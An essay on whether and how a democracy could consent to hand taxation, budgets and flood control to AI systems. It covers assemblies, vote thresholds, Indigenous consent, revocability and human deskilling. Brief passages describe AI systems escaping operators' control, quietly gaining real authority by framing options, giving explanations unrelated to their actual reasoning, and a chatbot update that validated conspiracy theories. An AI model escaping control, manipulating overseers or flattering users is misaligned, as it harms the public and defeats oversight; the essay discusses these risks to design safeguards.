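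Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have gone further, suggesting that a citizens' assembly join OpenAI's board or replace it. Such an assembly could bind its sponsor, unlike anything Meta or Anthropic has tried. But Lafont's objection would apply, because a hundred people would be making binding decisions for a billion users. The assembly might still be an improvement on the current board, which the users didn't choose either.

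*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a set of "Democracy Levels" for evaluating such efforts. These levels are useful mainly because they distinguish asking people for advice from giving them power, which company announcements tend to conflate.

### What an assembly should decide

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes using parallel juries to oversee very advanced AI. Each jury would have its own subject, such as safety or economic change, and a further jury would resolve conflicts between them. The work would be demanding for randomly chosen jurors, particularly on safety.

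Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, sorts the work into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to setting values, including how much risk a society will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. They are badly suited to working out why a system failed, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. They can't choose a response during an emergency, but they can help set limits on that response in advance.

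The division isn't quite this clean, because values and technical facts get mixed up. Members can't sensibly say how much risk to accept from an AI system if the experts disagree about how large the risk is. But an assembly can ask the experts why they disagree and decide who should bear the burden of proof.

Before the example referendum, an assembly could draft the options and the page of information for voters. It might decide that the emergency system may order people to leave their houses but may not detain anyone, and that a human official must be able to cancel an order. It shouldn't certify that the system is safe.

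After the first winter of floods, a new group of residents could review what the system had done. They could ask the woman who voted No whether the order to leave her house had come in time, and whether anyone had answered when she rang to question it.

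## Whose consent would be needed

If 60% of voters approve letting an AI system set taxes and order evacuations, a woman who voted No could complain to a citizens' assembly about an evacuation order, but she would still have to pay whatever tax the system set. If consent binds only the people who give it, the vote binds only those who voted Yes.

A national budget applies to everyone, even if 40% of voters opposed it. So anyone who thinks a referendum can hand public powers to AI has to explain how the Yes voters can commit everyone, including those who voted No.

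### Majority rule and the people who lose

Locke's answer in the *Second Treatise of Government* is that the losers agreed to majority rule earlier, when they joined the society:

1. A community begins with the consent of every member.
2. The members want it to act as one body, and a body can move in only one direction at a time.
3. It has to move where the greater force carries it, which Locke takes to be the will of the majority.
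4. So anyone who joins agrees to follow the majority, even when she disagrees with it. Otherwise joining would have committed her to nothing.

If Locke is right, the woman consented to the AI budget indirectly, by consenting to the procedure that produced it. But she was probably born in the country and never agreed to join it. Justice Harvard's lecture guide *Consenting Adults* explains that Locke relies on tacit consent here. His argument is therefore open again to Simmons's objection that nobody ever asks most residents whether they consent. The third step is also doubtful, since people can agree to act together without agreeing to majority rule. A club might require a two-thirds vote for every decision, and Locke allowed a community to agree to require more than a majority.

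Many democratic theorists don't think legitimacy requires consent. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people who share a society need common rules but will always disagree about them, and that an equal vote treats their judgements as equal. Someone who ignores the result because she lost puts her own judgement above everyone else's, which he considers wrong even if she never agreed to the vote.

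This is a better explanation of why the 40% might have to accept the result, but it depends on how equal the process was. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, points out that a democratic decision requires more than a correct count of the votes, because it also matters who could vote and who set the agenda. In the example, the ministers set the agenda alone and left out the option most voters might have preferred.

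Christiano's argument also supports a duty to accept the referendum result more strongly than a duty to accept the budgets that follow it. The woman owes respect to her fellow citizens' judgement that an AI system should set taxes, but the tax rate will be the judgement of the system, which isn't one of her fellow citizens. As with a central bank, the equal vote can bind her to the system's decisions only while she and the other voters have equal control over whether it keeps its powers.

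### What a majority may not hand over

A majority can't hand over a power it doesn't have. For example, a 60% vote to obey a matchmaking program would have no authority over the other 40%, or even over Yes voters who later changed their minds.

A majority can't use an equal vote to deny some of those voters an equal vote in future. Christiano thinks a democratic assembly loses its authority if it takes the vote or basic liberties away from some citizens, because its authority came from treating all citizens as equals. A referendum therefore couldn't authorise an AI system to decide who may vote next time.

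Constitutions protect such matters by preventing ordinary majorities from changing them. The Supreme Court of Canada has given three reasons for this: to protect individual rights, to protect vulnerable minorities, and to stop one level of government from taking powers that belong to another. The third reason would apply in the example if a city ran its own flood defences. A national vote alone couldn't give the system control of the city's floodgates, because that power would belong to the city.

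Most of the budget passes this test. Majorities already set taxes that their opponents have to pay, so they can probably also change how taxes are set. Emergency powers need more care. Ordering people out of a flooded street is ordinary government, but letting the system detain anyone who refuses would give it power over a basic liberty.

### How large a majority

Even for choices that a majority has the power to make, a simple majority might not be enough. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A 60% threshold does not treat the options alike, because 41 opponents can defeat 59 supporters.

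Anyone who proposes a higher threshold therefore has to explain why the existing arrangement deserves an advantage. Goodin thinks supermajorities can be more democratic for "big decisions", such as amending a constitution, and for protecting entrenched minorities. A further reason to require one for a handoff to AI is that wrongly voting Yes is the more serious mistake. It may be hard to reverse, whereas a country that wrongly votes No can vote again in a few years.

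Canada has thought about this more than most countries. In October 1995 Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, and the federal government then asked the courts whether the province could legally leave by itself. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment in Reference* (1998) held that a Yes vote wouldn't let Quebec leave on its own terms, however large the majority. But a clear majority on a clear question would oblige both sides to negotiate, and the negotiators would have to protect minorities. The court described this as a negotiation between two legitimate majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole.

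The court left politicians to decide what percentage would be a clear majority, calling this a "qualitative evaluation". Parliament responded with the Clarity Act, published by Justice Canada as *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (2000). It gives the House of Commons 30 days, or longer during an election, to decide whether a proposed question is clear. A question fails if it asks only for a mandate to negotiate or obscures the choice by mixing independence with other arrangements. After a referendum, the House considers the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it thinks relevant. The Act also requires the House to consider the formal views of Aboriginal peoples' representatives, which the Privy Council Office's *Draft Bill to give effect to the requirement for clarity* did not.

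The Act's weakness is that the House can decide how large a majority to require after seeing the result. Quebec's legislature objected and passed its own law, under which 50% plus one vote is enough. *El dictamen sobre la secessió de Quebec i la Llei de claredat*, a journal article, argues that ambiguity has some value and warns against overestimating the advantages of clarity. Vagueness may help two governments that have to keep negotiating, but it is much less helpful to voters, who can't tell what their votes will achieve. The dispute isn't over. The House of Commons' *An Act to repeal the Clarity Act* is before the current Parliament, and a party that favours sovereignty is taking office in Quebec. Its leader says a referendum isn't an immediate priority, according to Global News' *PQ leader says referendum not immediate priority* (2026).

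Montenegro did better in its 2006 independence referendum. The European Union proposed a 55% threshold before the vote, both sides accepted it, and 55.5% voted Yes. The result stood, although it cleared the threshold by only about 2,300 votes.

Turnout can matter as much as the Yes share of the vote. In 1979 Scotland needed Yes votes from 40% of its electorate to get its own assembly. Yes won 51.6% of the vote but only 32.9% of the electorate, so the plan failed. If 65% of adults took part in the example referendum, Yes voters would make up 39% of adults, just short of the threshold. But under a rule like Scotland's, not voting has the same effect as voting No, even for people who stay home because they don't care.

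It would be odd for the example country to copy any of these numbers exactly, but it should set its threshold in law before the campaign starts. The threshold should also be higher for handing powers over than for taking them back. If both required 60%, 41% of voters could keep the AI system in charge after everyone else had turned against it.

### Who counts as affected

The Future of Life Institute wants "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence, but its statement doesn't specify which country's public. Voting thresholds don't resolve this, because they apply only once someone has decided who votes.

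One popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to people's ordinary wish for a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. He adds that it often conflicts with the standard practice of giving a fixed group of citizens a vote on everything.

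It is hard to give a vote to everyone affected by a decision, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a rich country votes on whether to send food to a starving one. If it votes No, nothing changes for the starving people, so a rule that counts only those affected by the actual result would leave them out. Counting everyone whom any option on the ballot might affect would include them, but only if somebody had put food aid on the ballot. This rule is circular, because the agenda has to be set before the voters can be identified, but choosing the agenda is itself a decision that needs voters.

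Goodin avoids the circularity by giving a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He accepts that this points to a single worldwide democracy in which everybody can vote on everything. He also accepts that such a democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

He thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote randomly and cancel each other out. But even a slight bias among them could reverse the result. Suppose three million people vote in the example country, and Yes wins by 600,000 votes. If five billion outsiders joined the vote and chose at random, the gap between their Yes and No votes would usually be under 150,000, and Yes would still win. But if 50.01% of them voted No, perhaps because they disliked the country,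 No would gain a net million votes and win.

A narrower version, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote to everyone who has to obey the law in question. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even with the best form of this principle, and think it needs the all-affected principle as a supplement. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person, which would require measuring everyone's stake.

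Being affected also doesn't always give a person a claim to decide. Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice may change all their lives, but none of them gets a vote. Whether someone's consent is needed depends on whether going ahead without asking would wrong them. Shipping companies abroad may lose money if the AI system runs the country's ports well, but nobody needs their permission for that. A foreign farmer, however, would be wronged if the system flooded his farm without his consent.

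### A river that crosses a border

Suppose the river in the example flows on into a neighbouring country. During a storm, the AI system could save the capital by opening a floodgate and flooding farms across the border. The farmers there had no vote, and the people upstream can't consent for them, whether 60% or 100% agree.

International law already has a procedure for projects like this. Under the UN Watercourses Convention of 1997, a country planning a project that might significantly harm others along the river must first notify them and share its technical information. They normally have six months to reply, and during that time the planning country can't go ahead without their consent. The two sides must then negotiate, but the downstream country has no permanent veto. This procedure would suit the floodgates fairly well. The neighbours could agree on how much water the system may release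 and who pays for the damage, but they wouldn't get a vote on the upstream country's pensions.

The effects of a trust handoff could reach much further than a river. If the system might escape its operators' control and cause a catastrophe abroad, voters in one country could not accept that danger on behalf of people elsewhere. Requiring everybody's consent to every risk would stop almost everything, and countries already impose small risks on one another, for instance by flying airliners over each other's cities. But those flights follow agreed safety rules that also bind the airline's own government. An AI system that could endanger millions of foreigners should need at least as much international agreement as an airliner. A treaty could provide that agreement, perhaps with advice from a global assembly.

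### Free, prior and informed consent

Majorities have long given away things that belonged to Indigenous peoples. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, uses the standard of free, prior and informed consent. Under this standard, a people must be able to decide without pressure, before a project starts, with the relevant facts, and through its own institutions.

The effect of a refusal varies. The declaration isn't binding by itself, and it is strictest about moving people from their land or storing hazardous materials there. For new laws and most projects, it calls for states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which many governments interpret as a duty only to seek it.

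Some national laws go further. In Australia's Northern Territory, traditional owners can refuse mineral exploration on Aboriginal land, and the company generally has to wait five years before asking again. The federal government can override a refusal in the national interest. In India, the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that village assemblies must consider a planned bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills, which the Dongria Kondh people hold sacred. All 12 assemblies consulted rejected the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission the next year.

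Canada's rule is weaker. Governments there must consult Indigenous peoples before doing something that might harm their rights, but those peoples usually can't veto the decision. Even so, the rule recently hindered a referendum. In 2025 Mitch Sylvestre began a petition for a vote on whether Alberta should leave Canada. Treaties that First Nations made with Canada before Alberta existed cover much of the province. Feasby (2025), in *Chief Electoral Officer of Alberta v Sylvestre*, ruled that independence would contravene those treaties, and that First Nations needn't accept an independent Alberta in Canada's place. CBA Alberta's *Request for Input on Referendum Questions* (2026) notes that this conclusion drew on Cree principles of kinship and neighbourliness as well as on property and international law.

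Alberta changed its law, and Sylvestre applied again with almost the same question. Another judge quashed the new petition in May 2026 for three reasons, one of which was that the government had failed to consult the First Nations (Bankes, 2026, *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?*). The government then called a different vote (JURIST, *Alberta to vote in new independence referendum after adverse court rulings*). In preliminary results, about 75% chose to stay in Canada and just under 25% wanted a binding referendum on leaving (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *‘I will honour this mandate’*). Alberta is still appealing the consultation ruling (Hunt, 2026, *‘We think there were errors made in law’*).

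The result did not settle the hardest question, which Feasby had expressly declined to decide: whether a majority for independence could justify breaching the treaties. In 1995 the James Bay Crees voted before Quebec did, to try to prevent Quebec from answering that question for them. Parliament Audit's *When Quebec Tried to Leave Canada, the Crees Voted First* (2026) records that 96.3% chose to remain in Canada.

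The treaty point also applies to AI. If the example country had promised an island people that its ministers would manage their fishing grounds jointly with them, a national Yes vote wouldn't be enough to replace the ministers with software. The islanders made their agreement with a government, and they could refuse a substitute, just as the First Nations could refuse Alberta.

### Nuclear waste in Sweden and Finland

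Sweden and Finland could not choose a site to bury spent nuclear fuel unless the local council agreed, so the community that would bear the risk had a veto.

In Sweden, the waste company first looked for volunteers in the north. Storuman held a local referendum in 1995, and 71% voted against further investigation. Malå refused more narrowly two years later, and the company left both. It eventually chose Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station, and in 2020 the council there agreed by 38 votes to 7. The national government approved the project in January 2022. Swedish law lets the government override a council if the project is of the utmost national importance and no suitable alternative is available, but the government didn't need to use that power.

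Finland's law has no such exception. The council of Eurajoki, another town with a nuclear power station, voted in favour by 20 to 7 in January 2000. Parliament then approved the decision by 159 to 3.

Both towns depended on the nuclear industry for jobs, so they may not have been entirely free to refuse. Storuman and Malå are the best evidence that towns could refuse. Before choosing between the last two candidates, the industry also agreed to support development in both, with about three-quarters of the money going to the town that didn't get the repository, which made it hard to describe the payment as a bribe.

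The example country could give a similar veto to towns directly below the floodgates, since a mistake would flood them first. It couldn't give every district a veto over the budget, because if ten districts each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 11% of the time. Vetoes make sense for the few groups who face a special danger or hold a special right, and everyone else has to rely on an equal vote.

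Refusing an AI system is also simpler in one respect. When Malå said no, the waste still had to go somewhere else. If a town refuses to let an AI system run its floodgates, people can keep running them.

### Children and future people

The fuel under Östhammar will stay dangerous for about 100,000 years, and the 45 councillors who voted couldn't ask anyone who will live there after them. Goodin calls people who don't exist yet "ontologically disenfranchised". But he points out that his principle concerns interests, and somebody else can represent an interest. Courts appoint guardians for young heirs, for example. (If AI systems have interests, the principle would cover them too, which supports part of Adelstein's case for giving them political rights.)

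According to Goodin, a good guardian needs to know what is good for the people she represents and be willing to act on it when her own interests differ. Parents usually do fairly well on both counts, so he thinks voters can protect children and the near future reasonably well. Distant generations are harder to represent, because nobody knows what people will want from a government in 300 years and few voters would pay much higher taxes to benefit them.

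Some countries have appointed officials to represent future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations. A public body that doesn't follow a recommendation must publish its reasons. Hungary's commissioner for future generations had stronger powers, including going to court over environmental damage. But at the start of 2012 parliament folded the office into a general ombudsman's, a change that future people couldn't vote against.

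A trustee's agreement is different from the consent of the person affected. A mother's agreement makes her son's appendix operation permissible, but only because the operation is good for him. She couldn't sell his kidney, even for a price he might later think fair. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults must also protect a child's "right to an open future" by leaving important choices open until he is old enough to make them.

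On this basis, today's voters could justify using an AI system that protects children from floods, or one that plans a budget without leaving them large debts. Doing nothing would also affect the children, so their inability to consent isn't a reason to refuse every change. But the voters would exceed a trustee's powers if they gave up their children's say to lower their own taxes. They would also have to maintain the means of running the budget office, as a trustee has to maintain a house she will one day hand over.

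The proposed three-year mandate fits these limits well. Suppose the woman who voted No has a 15-year-old daughter. The daughter was too young to vote in the referendum, and her mother was outvoted, but the daughter will be 18 when the mandate comes up for renewal.

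## Whether consent could be permanent

The daughter's vote at 18 matters only if the country can still act on a No by then. The original ballot had no end date, so a Yes might have handed over control of the budget permanently. Several philosophers have argued that some powers can be delegated but never given up permanently.

### Powers that people can lend but not give away

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that adults should be free to run their own lives, but that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," he wrote. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of her liberty, and someone who sells herself gives up all future use of it.

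Mill's objection to slavery contracts doesn't apply to every irreversible choice. A kidney donor can't get the kidney back, but she goes on making her other decisions. By the same reasoning, a country may sell an island or flood a valley for a reservoir. Letting an AI system set every future budget is closer to a slavery contract, because the country gives up its power to choose.

Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Even if he was right, he was describing someone who gives up her own freedom, whereas voters in a referendum give up other people's as well.

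Jean-Jacques Rousseau applied a similar argument to whole peoples in *The Social Contract* (1762). He argued that a people can give someone the power to carry out its will, but it can't hand over the will itself. It can want what a ruler wants today, but it can't commit itself to wanting whatever he wants tomorrow. Rousseau rejected lawmaking by elected representatives on the same grounds, a view few people now share. But his point about tomorrow applies well to a ballot measure with no end date, because voters would be adopting the future decisions of systems that nobody has built yet.

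Locke described government as a trust. The people give a legislature power for certain purposes and can remove it if it betrays that trust. The legislature can't pass its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only delegated it. But Locke didn't think the people could take their power back at will. They regain it only if their rulers forfeit it through misconduct, or when a time limit set at the start runs out. An AI system that governed competently under a mandate with no end date might therefore keep its power indefinitely.

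In 1689 the English Parliament promised that its members' descendants would obey William and Mary "for ever". Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no generation has the right to bind later ones in this way. He thought old laws stay in force only because living people could repeal them and haven't.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should expire after about 19 years, because he had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. He thought a right of repeal was a poor substitute because factions and private interests could block it. Madison answered that regular expiry would unsettle property and could leave the country without a government. Madison was right about most laws. The law against murder, for example, doesn't need a new vote every 19 years. Jefferson's doubt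 about repeal is more serious for AI, because voters could have the right to end an arrangement but depend on it too much to do so.

### Tying oneself to the mast

People can sometimes get what they want only by taking options away from their later selves. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the political theorist Jon Elster, made a scene from Homer's *Odyssey* the standard example of this self-binding. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. Similarly, someone with bipolar disorder might tell her doctors, while she is well, to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses.

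Many countries have limited their own governments' power by making their central banks independent, so that politicians can't cut interest rates just before an election. Voters might similarly want to put an AI in charge of a budget so that no future government could divert the money.

Daniel Kokotajlo gives a stronger example in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. The United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, but neither can trust human leaders to keep their word. They might trust suitably designed AI systems to enforce the promise. The promise would reassure neither country if the other could switch the systems off, so in this case the benefit depends on neither being able to back out.

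Ulysses is still carrying out his own will while he is tied to the mast. He chose to be tied, to serve an aim he still has after the Sirens' song ends, and he knew roughly how long it would last. His crew gain nothing by keeping him there, and they untie him once the ship has passed the island. A permanent AI budget differs in nearly every respect. The Yes voters would bind the people who voted No and everyone born later, the supplier would profit from the commitment, and it would never end.

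Elster later became more cautious about the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that people who write constitutions often aim to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations, rather than themselves.

Some constitutions contain permanent rules. Germany's prohibits amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This prohibition limits later majorities so that they remain able to govern themselves. Permanently handing decisions to AI would take that ability away, so the German clause is a poor precedent for it.

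Kokotajlo's treaty is easier to defend if the AI systems only enforce it and the two countries can end it together. Neither country could then break it alone, but later generations could still agree to end it.

### Whether AI systems would hand power back

On a Forethought podcast, Matthew Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people should be able to take back control after handing decisions to AI, or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast".

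In his essay as Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein says an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. He also wants developers to train AI systems to be wary of locking in values. But he doesn't think the risk of irreversibility settles the matter in favour of human control, because people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't find it obvious that leaving power with humans, when it might later pass to AI, is safer than giving it to AI when it might later return to humans.

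Handing power to AI is harder to reverse than keeping it. People who keep power can still hand it over next year, but once they have given it to a far more capable system, they may need that system's cooperation to get it back. Training AI systems to cooperate would help, but voters would then have to trust that the training had worked, and they might want power back because they had lost that trust.

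Cleo Nardo is more hopeful that AI systems would return power by themselves. In *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post from August 2026, Nardo gives four reasons why they might:

- They conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, for example because too few people had agreed to it.
- They have finished a limited job, such as dealing with a rival's dangerous AI.
- They can't go further without becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar situations, and can't make sure they would stay trustworthy if they did.
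- They discover that their own aims are wrong, but are still honest enough to step down.

Nardo thinks this is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle human decision-making institutions during a handoff. That is good advice even if the four reasons are optimistic, because people would also need those institutions if they took power back themselves. But a public can't revoke its consent if it has to wait for an AI system to decide that returning power would be good for it.

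A commenter on the post warned that institutions can continue to exist formally while losing the competence to take decisions back from AI. Reviewing an AI system's proposals doesn't give people practice at producing their own, and if the system does well, nothing exposes the loss.

### The legal right to withdraw

To revoke consent, people need the legal right to withdraw a power they have handed to AI, the practical ability to exercise that power themselves again, and some way to notice when they should withdraw it.

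*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, offers a model for the legal right. It argues that a user must be able to end the agent's authority without closing the account, and that doing so must cancel the agent's credentials and stop anything it has started automatically. If the user can't effectively revoke that authority, delegating begins to resemble giving the account away. A country should likewise be able to dismiss its AI budget-setter without losing its budget. The law would have to state which budget applies immediately afterward, cut off the system's access to the treasury's accounts and halt any payments the system had scheduled.

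Ministers also need to be able to take back part of the power. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which AI products went wrong, and finds few controls between fully on and fully off. When an AI feature at the design company Figma had problems, for example, the company disabled all of it. A government that could only switch off all its AI at once might tolerate bad pension decisions for years to avoid losing good tax forecasts.

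The same paper points out that people can undo an action only if its designers preserved the means to reverse it. Suppose an AI system with a five-year mandate sells the state's forests or signs a 30-year contract. Voters could dismiss it when its mandate ends and still be stuck with its decisions for decades, so it should need Parliament's approval for any major commitment that outlasts its term.

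### The ability to run things again

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, which was then on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those also done without AI in the three months after.

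Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

The tool may not have caused all of this. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The centres also carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, largely because Poland had suspended a screening programme, which freed up appointments. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which might have happened by chance after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.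 Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using an AI tool. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after they lost it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial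 could have missed a modest change.

Both results could be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study and calls that evidence an early signal. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the effect needs more research and that there is no established way to prevent it.

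If skills come back quickly, a country could withdraw from a handoff after a few difficult months. But these doctors all kept performing colonoscopies, and the AI only pointed out possible growths. Staff at a budget office whose AI system writes the whole budget get much less practice. They could lose more skill than the doctors did, though studies of colonoscopy can't show how much more.

Testing the staff would show whether people could still take over from AI. *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to expecting pilots to be able to fly by hand when the automation fails. It says a real fallback has explicit triggers for when AI must return control. Its concern is systems that people couldn't operate for more than 72 hours. A treasury could easily survive a three-day gap, but a gap that long at a floodgate might destroy the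 town below.

### Noticing that withdrawal is due

Voters have no reason to take a power back if they can't see that anything is wrong. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that chooses and frames the options can gain real authority while managers still sign off on every decision. Those managers can also get the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against putting people in a "moral crumple zone", where they have no meaningful control and serve only to absorb liability.

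Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, researchers at the think tank RAND, have modelled how groups lose control of their decisions in this way. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

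The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If ministers rejected 12% of the system's proposals in its first year and 1% in its fifth, the system may have improved, or the ministers may have stopped reading the proposals. An auditor could check whether they still read them by occasionally including a badly flawed one, as airport security managers test screeners with images of fake weapons.

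Residents will notice some faults before any auditor does. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after about a week, because users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that public complaints shouldn't have to go viral to have an effect. They propose permanent systems that collect people's reports about a particular AI system, look for patterns and trigger action when certain patterns appear. The United States already collects reports of vaccine side effects in this way.

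A reporting system would work well for evacuations. One family that got its order too late might have been unlucky, but 40 such families on the same stretch of river would suggest a fault. Reporting would work less well for the budget, because someone who waits longer for an operation can't tell whether the AI system gave hospitals too little money.

### Limits borrowed from administrative law

Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests adapting the American rules for such delegation. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. The agency must announce proposed rules and consider public comments. Courts may not be able to judge whether a technical decision was correct, but they can check that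 the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification made up later.

A court could check whether the example country's AI system had met a standard like "Keep the debt below 60% of national income, and cut no pension without Parliament's approval", but "Set a good budget" would be useless. The US Supreme Court has accepted some very vague standards, such as acting in the "public interest", which suggests the standard has to be this specific.

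The rule about true reasons is harder to apply because an AI system can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. Caputo hopes that research on the inner workings of AI systems will eventually make their reasons easier to check than an official's. Until then, a court would do better to test the budget against the stated limits than to rely on the system's explanation.

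Sunset clauses make a power expire unless the legislature renews it. In Texas, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public has reviewed state agencies since 1977. By 2023 the state had abolished 95 agencies on the commission's advice, although it merged 53 of these into other agencies or transferred some of their work. Those agencies could close because someone else could do their work or nobody needed it done.

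Powers with an expiry date don't always expire. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

### How a five-year term could become permanent

Suppose the example country gives the AI system a five-year term, and voters must approve each renewal. At the start, the budget office has 200 people who have prepared a national budget themselves, and it needs at least 100 of them to do so again. Each year 10% of those remaining leave, and their replacements learn only to review the AI system's work.

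| Renewal vote | Experienced staff left | Could a No take effect at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 118 | Yes |
| Year 10 | 70 | No |
| Year 15 | 41 | No |

The office falls below 100 experienced people in year seven, when no vote is due. The law hasn't changed, and the ministers haven't threatened anyone. But in year ten they can truthfully say that a No vote would leave the country without a workable budget. If 80% then vote Yes, public support will seem to have grown from the original 60%, though many of those voters may have seen no alternative.

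Shorter terms would give voters more chances to withdraw consent in time, but the staff would still leave. The country also has to keep training new people by having them do the work. Every second year, the budget office could prepare a complete budget without AI, and once in each term Parliament could adopt the human version. Flood controllers could run the gates themselves for a few weeks each year, with simulated storms to practise on.

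An independent body should test both teams a year before each renewal vote and publish the results. If either team failed, the government would have to hire and train more people and return some of the work to them before holding the vote.

This would be expensive, and the better the AI system performed, the more the human staff would look like a waste of money. A finance minister short of cash would be tempted to cut them first. The country could protect their funding in its constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't remove it. That would be self-binding of the German sort, because it would restrict later voters' budget choices to preserve their ability to say No.
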